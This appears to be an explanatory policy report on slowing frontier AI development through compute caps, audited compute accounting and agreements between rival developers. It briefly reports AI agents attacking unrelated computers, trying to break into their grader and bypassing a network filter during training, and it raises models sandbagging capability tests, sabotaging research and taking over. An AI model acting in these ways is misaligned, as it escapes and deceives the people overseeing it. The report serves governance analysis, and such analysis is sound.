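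Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

If only American developers accepted the cap, Chinese developers might catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. But a 15 percent cap would delay American developers by a year, which is longer than their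 present lead, so the conclusion holds for that cap only if Chinese developers also slow down considerably.

### What counts as a capabilities activity

Developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to call their work something other than capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count compute toward the cap if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. They admit that it is hard to give a crisp definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as developers can't use the exempt compute to speed up capabilities substantially.

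Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start with the goals of the definition. Restricting the compute used for these activities should slow AI progress a great deal, including when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape the limit. The rules should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

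Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield exclude narrow safety activities and narrow product development. They want companies to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety, and they value outside access to models because it spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do. They suggest removing one or both exemptions if the rules prove too hard to apply.

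The next table applies these principles, together with Larsen and Dean's rule about mixed effects, to five hypothetical projects.

| Project | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI agents to write software for the next training run | Capabilities | The inference supports training |
| Researchers develop a training method that makes models both more honest and better at long tasks | Capabilities | Work with both effects counts |
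| Researchers look for signs of deception inside a finished model | Narrow safety | The work has little use in building a stronger model |
| Engineers adapt a finished model to a hospital's billing system | Narrow product development | The change helps with one task and does not improve the general model |
| A product team trains a model on thousands of new coding tasks because customers want better code | Capabilities | Better coding also speeds up AI research |

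The hospital project would move into the capabilities group if the developer later trained its general model on the results. The deception project could move too, if its findings improved training. An experiment that takes a few hundred GPU-hours could go in either group, since Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible when accounting for compute, although such an experiment can still lead to an important algorithm.

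Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than exempt one that speeds up AI. If a developer reports meeting a 15 percent cap but has misclassified another 10 percent of its compute as safety work, its true capabilities share is 25 percent, and the delay falls from 11 months to about 7. If the auditors instead count safety work that uses 5 percent of compute as capabilities work, the true capabilities share is 10 percent, and the delay rises to 14 months. A loophole is also likely to grow once companies find it, because they can move more work into it.

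This preference partly works against safety. Safety projects that the rules classify as capabilities work count toward the same cap as a developer's training runs, and the developer may well drop them first because they earn less. The honesty method in the table is the kind of work a safety team might want most.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Most research in an AI company probably serves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator knows less about it than the company does. The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the code and results of work that counts towards the safety minimum, so that the regulator doesn't have to judge each project. A developer that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for work that also benefited all its competitors.

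The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise to about 25 percent if the work turned out to be mostly about safety. Developers could keep some details secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. Otherwise, they might protect their secrets by running safety experiments on outdated code, which would make the results less useful for their actual models.

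Publication removes most of the competitive reason to cheat, but it doesn't prevent accidental progress, which then reaches every developer at once. To account for this, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research using 25 percent of compute advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. This makes the effective capabilities share under its plan 10 percent instead of 5. With a starting share of 66 percent, the simple formula then gives a delay of about 14 months instead of 19.

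These side effects also make it harder to choose a fixed share in advance. Gan compares constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works with the best constant shares chosen with that knowledge. In his tests, the early choices do only slightly worse unless safety research also advances capabilities. In that case, a share that seemed acceptable may use up more of the permitted cost than expected.

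A developer could obey a 15 percent cap and still make progress by getting much more out of each GPU-hour. The METR employee whom thezvi quotes on perplexity says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Pachocki's perplexity limit would cover some of these gains. Sam Altman has endorsed that limit, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

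### Growth under a fixed share

If a developer's total number of chips grows fivefold a year, cutting the share used to make models more capable from 66 to 15 percent keeps the number used for that purpose below its original level for only eleven months. Holding that number at its level just after the cut would require lowering the cap from 15 percent to 3 percent after one year and 0.6 percent after two.

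The AI Futures Project points out that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, even though time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's equation produces the same pattern. The table below divides his 18-month period into three equal parts and gives the time each would take under a 15 percent cap instead of a 66 percent share.

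| Progress made at full speed in | Time under the cap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Months 7–12 | 8.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Months 13–18 | 7.7 months | 1.7 months |

About half of the delay comes in the first third of the progress, and less than a fifth comes in the last third. By that last third, the developer has been slowed for so long that its total compute is much larger than it would have been at the same capability in the full-speed case.

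A cap that tightened as models became more capable would move some of the delay to later stages. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure the capabilities of developers' internal models and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. Developers might make their models do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this, for instance by training the models further on the tested tasks.

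Another of its options is to let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow progress less than the minimum shares at first and more later, because a nine-month-old model falls further behind the newest one as progress speeds up. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals.

### More compute for customers

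Larsen and Dean's example gives customers about two and a half times as much compute as before. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues like this kind of pacing because it could spread the benefits of existing models faster. If automated AI research passes an agreed danger threshold, they would encourage developers to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and wider use. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and would prepare for it but not start yet.

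Wider use carries its own risks, because more customers mean more chances for misuse and more AI agents with access to other people's systems. In Gan's model, some danger builds up for as long as AI of a given capability is in use, and slower research prolongs that exposure. Training a stronger model adds a different danger, which slower research doesn't change. A developer would therefore need to expand its safeguards as it took on more customers, as the developer in the example does.

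A developer can also get training data from its customers, either by using their conversations or by letting another company generate data with its model and then buying that data. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean would allow training on customers' conversations but count the compute used to generate those conversations as capabilities compute.

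Revenue is harder to control. If extra sales let a developer buy twice as much compute as it had planned, the compute it could spend on capabilities under the same cap would also double, and the eleven-month delay would shrink to about six. So large an effect is unlikely in the short run, partly because chip supply responds slowly and some of the money would only raise prices. Customers also prefer new models, so a developer that slowed its research might struggle to sell that much more use of older ones. Weaker sales would limit the new purchases, but they would also make the cap more expensive for the developer and give it a stronger reason to resist.

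Gan asks whether customers should give up compute for safety instead of receiving more. He looks for the source of compute that reduces danger most for each unit of service customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capabilities research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends.

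In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety work from customers does less harm than taking it from capabilities research if customers would have more than 63.5 percent of the compute after that period. If all the chips freed from research could serve customers, they would have 95 percent, so they would lose a lot from delay. If none could, customers would stay at 45 percent, and capabilities research should give up compute as well. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project example, safety work using compute taken from customers reduces it to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. The best rule he tested that also slows research improves on this by less than one percentage point. These figures follow from assumptions about risk and are not estimates of it.

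The answer changes for a developer that spends more than 64 percent of its compute on research. Gan finds that capabilities research is then the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could use every chip it frees. He places Anthropic above 64 percent because at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But up to 7 percentage points of that is free access to Claude, and the remaining 66 percent includes safety research. If Anthropic spends more than 2 percent of its compute on safety, its capabilities share could be below 64 percent.

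## How outsiders could check a developer's compute accounts

Anthropic's published figures are too coarse to show whether its capabilities share is above Gan's 64 percent line. Anyone enforcing a cap on that share would need much more detailed accounts and a way to verify them.

### Why a promise needs checking

A developer can gain by breaking a promise about compute if nobody can tell. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had reportedly broken its 2023 compute pledge only after the leaders of its alignment team resigned and unnamed sources talked to the press.

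Public claims by AI companies are often hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 model creators, using only the information released with them, and could directly verify 21 percent, or about 13. The sample is small and an unverifiable claim may still be true, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs better evidence. Governments have the same difficulty with each other. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an international agreement can depend on whether each state can determine that the others are complying.

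Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching chips off needs verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a developer regularly reports how it used its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. The need is fairly obvious for a cap on the capabilities share, but he argues that it extends to rules that never mention compute. For example, if a developer has not monitored its AI agents as a rule requires, the regulator might forbid it to start large training runs until it does, and somebody would then have to check that none of its data centres is running one.

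A developer could also get around a rule that staff may use only older models for AI research. It could run its newest model on machines the auditors can't see, or have another company do the research and send back the results.

Lifland also thinks it is a mistake to delay training runs without also slowing research on algorithms. Improvements would pile up unused, which he calls a software overhang. Developers could apply them all at once when the regulator approved a run, and Chinese competitors might steal them in the meantime. To slow this research, a regulator has to know how much compute developers use for experiments.

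The argument supports a complete count of compute more than public reports. Lifland accepts that auditors could verify the allocation without publishing it, and says he has medium confidence in the arguments. There may also be a cheaper method. AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify a developer's allocation, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. But an employee who knows about only one suspicious project can't account for the whole company's workloads.

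### From workload logs to a public report

In Larsen and Dean's procedure for VCAD, the developer first creates a database of every workload that uses its compute. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type, time and responsible person or account. Entries for R&D also list the code and datasets, while those for inference list the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

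Entries also link to related jobs. An AI agent may start an experiment that starts other agents, and the links let an auditor trace all of these jobs back to the original project. Without them, a large research project could look like hundreds of unrelated small ones.

The developer then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI systems and staff classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities. The developer also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use.

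Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Besides the percentages, each report would give the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the developer would draw at random, weighting the draw toward projects that used more compute.

A small developer with 10,000 H100s and 15,000 A100s, for example, would have 3.36 million H100-hours and 5.04 million A100-hours to account for over two weeks (336 hours). Three A100s count as one H100 in this example.

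| Use | Raw GPU-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 2,520,000 on H100s | 2,520,000 | 50% |
| Serving customers | 3,780,000 on A100s | 1,260,000 | 25% |
| Looking for signs of deception in a finished model | 504,000 on H100s | 504,000 | 10% |
| Idle | 336,000 on H100s and 1,260,000 on A100s | 756,000 | 15% |
| Total | 8,400,000 | 5,040,000 | 100% |

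If the developer had added up GPU-hours without converting between chip types, training would have come to only 30 percent of the total. Changing the conversion ratio to count an A100 as half an H100 would reduce the training share from 50 to 43 percent, even though the developer's work would be the same. No single ratio is right for every purpose, because one chip may be much faster than another at training but only a little faster at serving customers. Auditors would have to make sure that a developer did not choose whichever ratio gave the lowest capabilities share.

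Idle compute has a similar effect. Training takes 50 percent of all the developer's compute but 59 percent of the compute in use, so a developer could lower its reported training share by leaving older chips idle and counting them in the total. A rule would have to specify whether the total includes idle compute.

The developer's answer about whether it feeds results into training can also change the figures. If it trained on conversations that used a fifth of its customer compute, capabilities compute would rise from 50 to 55 percent of its total.

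### Missing compute and mislabelled work

According to Lifland, an auditor must establish that the compute they can see follows the reported allocation, and that the developer is not using other compute that the auditor can't see.

The logs can go wrong in both respects. A developer may leave compute out, for instance when a contractor runs experiments or generates data for it on the contractor's own machines. It may also give capabilities work another label. Let s be the reported capabilities share and m the share of reported compute that is really capabilities work under another name. Let h be the amount of missing compute, as a fraction of the reported total, and suppose the developer uses all of it for capabilities. Then

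true capabilities share = (s + m + h) / (1 + h)

If a developer reports that 15 percent of its compute went to capabilities work, but has mislabelled another 5 percent and left out capabilities compute equal to 5 percent of the reported total, the true share is 0.25/1.05, or about 24 percent. The amount of capabilities compute is two thirds higher than reported.

Larsen and Dean worry most about these two problems, partly because neither requires anyone to lie. Staff who know the company is close to its cap will tend to describe a doubtful project as safety work, and a manager may hire a contractor for ordinary reasons and never think of the contractor's chips. They therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither. They also warn of deliberate deception by executives and of internal conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about.

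The random sample of projects would give some protection against mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities group were capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including some of it. If only 1 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be 26 percent for one report but over 99 percent across a year's 26 reports. These figures hold only if a reader could recognise capabilities work from a short description, and a developer would have every reason to make that description vague.

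Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give developers a strong motive to cheat. They argue that more auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The system has yet to be set up, so this figure is a projection that depends on how well Larsen and Dean have anticipated the ways of cheating.

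The effect of a 6 percent error depends on whether it is a percentage of the developer's total compute or of its capabilities compute. If it is 6 percent of total compute, a reported capabilities share of 15 percent could really be 21 percent, and the delay from a 15 percent cap would fall from 11 months to about 8.5. If it is 6 percent of capabilities compute, the true share would be 15.9 percent, and the developer would gain only about two weeks. An error of 6 percent of total compute would be worse under a stricter cap of 3 percent, where it could triple the developer's capabilities compute.

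*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, makes a more basic objection to relying on totals. It argues that a verifier needs evidence about each workload, because the split between training and inference is not enough to detect covert AI development. One way to provide this evidence is to record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the workload's data, while the chips are running. Nobody can feasibly construct a different workload with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't substitute an innocent one when an inspector later asks to see the original. The inspector could also rerun a sample of workloads and compare the results.

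The post assumes the hardest case, in which the two sides are hostile states. An American auditor checking an American company could enter the buildings, question staff and read the code, and could go to court if the company refused. VCAD can therefore begin with less technology than a treaty would need, though the extra technology would make its results more reliable.

### Cloud providers as checkers

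Developers that rent their hardware leave records with the companies that own it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these compute providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and verify identities to prevent money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, record how much computing power each customer used, verify certain facts about customers' workloads and, in some cases, cut off customers that broke the rules.

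Compute providers already have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to measure how much compute a workload used and to distinguish large-scale training from inference. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't currently tell which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

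A compute provider's records would leave a large gap in checking a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the provider might see much the same activity whether a model was being trained or answering customers. The records would be most useful for checking total compute. If Anthropic's suppliers reported renting it more GPU-hours than appeared in its logs, an auditor would know the logs were incomplete.

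Anthropic has at least nine large suppliers, so the auditor would have to collect records from all of them. Some would also be poor neutral checkers, since Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic as well as renting compute to it. All the suppliers would lose money by cutting it off. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI can use their own companies' data centres, so their providers are hardly independent. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in such cases, so that a developer can't escape them by calling its use internal.

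Governments have begun to use providers in a narrower way. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the American rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. The authorities will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. The rule uses providers to find out who is renting chips, which is much easier than finding out why. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

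### Registries, inspections and power data

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and sorts their measures into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals concentrate on monitored facilities and cover the other two tasks less. VCAD has the same emphasis, since most of it concerns compute the developer has already logged.

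The next table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own logs | The purpose of each workload | The developer writes them |
| Cloud providers' records | How much compute a customer rented | Little information about purpose |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | No information about use |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips run declared workloads | Undeclared sites |
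| Satellite images and power data | Whether a large data centre exists | Small sites, and who uses the chips |

A registry of new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which researchers matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, but matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. That work covered only large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace many of the other chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

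An auditor could use the registry to calculate the total GPU-hours that the logs have to match. In the example above, 25,000 chips over 336 hours come to 8.4 million GPU-hours, and the developer would have to account for all of them. It could still hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. Power meters would help detect this, since a busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one.

Satellites can find large undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

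Electricity records are also less useful for small sites. Even at 10 megawatts, a data centre's steady demand resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 would be about 6 percent of the capacity Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Secret sites are therefore probably a smaller problem for auditing a frontier developer than ordinary contracts to use other companies' data centres, which are in plain view. Secret sites would matter more if the compute allowed for a training run were capped at a low level.

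Opinions differ on how much of this is ready. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. The two views are easier to reconcile on the amount of compute than on its allocation, because counting chips is much simpler than proving to a suspicious rival what the chips are doing.

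### Secrets, privacy and false reports

Detailed accounts could expose trade secrets. A rival that saw the share of a developer's compute used for training jump from one fortnight to the next could guess that a new model was coming. Publishing the figures a few months late, or as a quarterly average, would reduce this problem, but a late report is less useful to competitors whose own restraint depends on it. The auditors would still see the current figures, along with code and plans that would be very valuable to rivals.

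Customers' privacy also limits the evidence. Some business customers' contracts require the developer to delete their prompts and the model's answers. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, the logs would record how many tokens these customers used, but not the text. An auditor could confirm that the compute served an outside account, but couldn't read the conversations to check whether the customer was doing AI research for the developer.

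Engineers are trying to avoid both problems by keeping confidential material where it is. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, and the outside party learns only what both sides agreed to disclose. In principle, engineers could add the system to existing AI hardware with off-the-shelf parts, but it still depends on guards and inspectors to make sure the devices are wired correctly.

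Auditors are in short supply. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid progress and the rising cost of compute are straining them further. Compute accounting needs different skills from testing models. Accounting firms could perhaps supply some of these skills, but deciding whether an experiment counts as capabilities work takes people who understand AI research, and most of those people work for the developers.

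Honest reporting also depends on the penalties for false reporting. Larsen and Dean would begin by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on compute about every 30 minutes in the first half of 2026. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. A company that misleads investors in those reports risks shareholder lawsuits and action by regulators. Larsen and Dean expect this would make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully before signing them.

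If developers were strictly liable for every mistake, they might publish very wide ranges or refuse to take part, because classifying projects involves judgement and each doubtful case could bring a lawsuit. The law could instead punish false statements that a company made knowingly or carelessly, and require prompt correction of other errors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such agreements, lists trade secrets, the allocation of liability and private lawsuits among the risks.

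### What developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published accounts of this kind as of early December 2026. In the 10 November post, Lifland treats VCAD as something companies still have to set up.

Anthropic's registration statement comes closest. It carries legal liability for false statements, as Larsen and Dean recommend, but it gives dollar amounts over six months, and outsiders had to work out parts of the split. The number of H100-equivalent hours per dollar can also vary widely between contracts, so shares of spending may not match shares of compute.

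Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who could check compute accounts if the companies gave them access to complete logs. OpenAI's published perplexity scores do not show how much compute the company used or for what purpose.

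## Voluntary delays and agreements between competing developers

Without audited compute accounts, a developer that slows down can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complain that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Better information would lead rivals to slow down only if each would rather slow down than race once it knew the others were slowing down.

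### Two rivals and two choices

Suppose two equally strong developers share a market worth 100 units, and each can either hold back or race. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it takes g units from the other. Racing also endangers both. If one developer races, each loses d1 units on average, and if the other races too, each loses a further d2. It seems reasonable to make d2 smaller than d1, because the danger depends mostly on the fastest developer's speed.

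The table gives one developer's payoff when g is 20 and d2 is 5, for a low and a high value of d1.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff if d1 = 10 | Payoff if d1 = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 60 | 40 |
| Holds back | Races | 20 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 35 | 15 |

When d1 is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 35 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back. When d1 is 30, it is an assurance game, in which each developer does best by matching the other's choice. They may both hold back and get 50 each, or both race and get 15 each, depending on what each expects the other to do.

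In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than d1, and an assurance game if g lies between d2 and d1. Two companies that disagree about the danger can therefore believe they are playing different games. A bigger prize can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as happens in the right-hand column if g rises from 20 to 40.

In an assurance game, a developer has to judge the probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice if

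p × (d1 − g) > (1 − p) × (g − d2)

or, after rearranging,

p > (g − d2) / (d1 − d2)

With the numbers above, p has to exceed 15/25, or 60 percent. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If a developer has five rivals and each is 90 percent likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going ahead even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

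Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose less if they cooperate and others don't, gain less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and do worse if nobody cooperates. Trust corresponds to p in the game, and the other four to the payoffs in the table. They suggested developers could improve these conditions by doing research together and letting outsiders examine more of their work.

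Rival developers are seldom equally advanced. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while the developer behind it speeds up to overtake it. According to the article, the follower stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The table shows why this belief matters. A follower that puts d1 at 10 races whatever the leader does, but one that puts it at 30 will hold back if it trusts the leader to do the same.

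### What conditional promises change

A developer can promise to hold back if its rival does too. In the assurance game, it may not need a formal agreement. It can visibly hold back first, and the rival then gets 50 by holding back and 40 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back first fails because the rival gets 60 by racing and only 50 by holding back. Breaking the promise must then carry a penalty greater than the 10 units a developer gains by doing so.

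Future competition can supply the penalty. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each developer holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Cheating gains 10 units immediately and loses 15 in each later round, when both get 35 instead of 50. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the threat prevents cheating if

15 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10

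which means that δ must be at least 0.4. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, δ has to be at least 0.63. Slow or unreliable checking can thus be enough to ruin an agreement that would otherwise have held. The threat is also weak if developers think that one more round could decide the whole race, as they might if AI systems were about to start designing their own successors.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out a procedure for frontier developers based on conditional promises. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the capability, take precautions, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

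Because all developers pause at once, the one that reports a danger doesn't fall behind. It may still be tempted to test less thoroughly, since a failed test stops its own work too. Alaga and Schuett considered organising the scheme through voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Voluntary pauses suit developers in an assurance game, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma need a contract or a law with penalties.

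### Pauses and promises in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a developer that expects its rivals to race, since a developer with a large lead loses much less by pausing alone. But the change also gave rivals one less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back.

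In July, employees of AI developers called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That month, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to the task OpenAI had given them, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its own work. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a pause that OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.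 OpenAI made these pauses unilaterally, but in response to failures it needed to fix anyway, so they are weak evidence that it would slow down to follow a common rule.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) then argued for a slower pace across the industry. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more about alignment from current models than they could from those of 2023.

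His plan had three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that admitting evaluators lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is a small success for conditional cooperation, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying a model.

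UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced that it had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The company said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also postponed some product launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

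Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security research can continue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

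Altman and Brockman's statement came a few hours later. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, with perplexity as one of the measures. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI announced no new delay, and UA.News points out that it explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

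### How far rivals can rely on these steps

A voluntary delay reassures rivals only if they believe it is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic had also already told investors, in its October registration statement, that it was delaying a new base model for more than a month. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

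Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates and might also be able to check the 14-day rule. However, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

A rival also needs to know what Anthropic would do if everyone else agreed to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. Thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, Anthropic is offering to cooperate on slowing progress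 but not on halting it.

Amodei's theory of how one company influences others relies less on promises and more on competition for staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This pressure lowers the gain from racing, g, because a less careful developer has more trouble hiring. Amodei admits that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

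### Which steps used less compute

A pause in training reduces the compute spent on capabilities if the chips stand idle or serve customers in the meantime, because GPU-hours cannot be saved for later. The pause makes little difference if the developer moves the chips to other capabilities research.

| Step | What the company stopped or moved | Likely effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning before release | Lower capabilities compute, unless other research took the chips |
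| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Probably the largest temporary reduction |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | The start of one large run, by at least six weeks | Moves the run's compute to a later date |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Moves inference to older models or to safety work |
| Staff transfers at Anthropic | Dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 to follow | None directly |
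| OpenAI's security sprint | A quarter of production engineering projects | None directly |

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* attributes the figure for the security sprint to Brockman. Only OpenAI's pauses are likely to have reduced compute use much, and outsiders can't tell by how much. None of the steps is known to have reduced the compute either company has on order.

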